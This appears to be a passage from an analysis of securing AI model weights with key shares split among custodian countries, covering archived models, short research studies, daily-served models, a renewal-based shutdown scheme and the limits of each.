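For an archive that may never be opened, the split key provides most of the protection. No machine in the archive holds readable weights, so a thief needs the encrypted file and either six shares or a way to break the cipher. The main gap is any unencrypted copy the developer has kept. The custodians do not need a TEE or multi-party computation while the archive stays closed. Share repair is most useful in this case because the key has to survive for so long.

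A split key lets the custodians control whether and when the model is opened, for example for researchers to study, but it does not protect the weights while the model is open. If a single opening carried a 1% chance that someone copies the weights, that risk would be about 870 times the earlier estimate for a thief who spends ten years trying to collect six shares that the countries refresh every year.

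The custodians should therefore put most of their effort into the site. A facility with guards from several countries and no connection to the outside suits a study that lasts days or weeks. A TEE can add some protection against individual technicians. Multi-party computation would be too slow, and it would hide the numbers that researchers need to see if they want to examine the model's internal calculations.

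Before the study ends, the site's machine can re-encrypt the weights with a new release key. The custodians normally avoid re-encryption because it exposes the weights, but here the machine already has them in readable form. If the custodians used threshold decryption, they can encrypt the new release key with the same public key and keep their existing shares. They should then destroy the old encrypted copies and any hardware that held readable weights. If nobody copied the weights, the archive is as well protected as before, but the custodians cannot prove that nobody did.

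A model that serves users every day always has readable weights on many machines. The split key controls only which machines may start. If 100 servers each restarted once a month, the custodians would have to approve more than three key releases a day. They would soon automate this, which means keeping their shares on connected computers instead of in vaults. Even then, a thief would probably find it easier to attack one of the servers than to steal the shares.

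The Weight Custody Manifest offers one way to keep some control. A server must renew its permission at set intervals or stop serving the model and erase its key. If each renewal required six of nine countries, any four could shut down the service by refusing. But this works only on servers that follow these rules. Siddique also notes that a program's own record of having stopped does not prove that the memory is empty.

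Users of a daily service can learn something about the weights without breaking into anything. As Long and colleagues point out, researchers showed in 2024 that they could recover one layer of a commercial language model by sending it ordinary queries. Neither splitting the key nor hiding the weights inside a TEE prevents this, because users have to receive readable answers.
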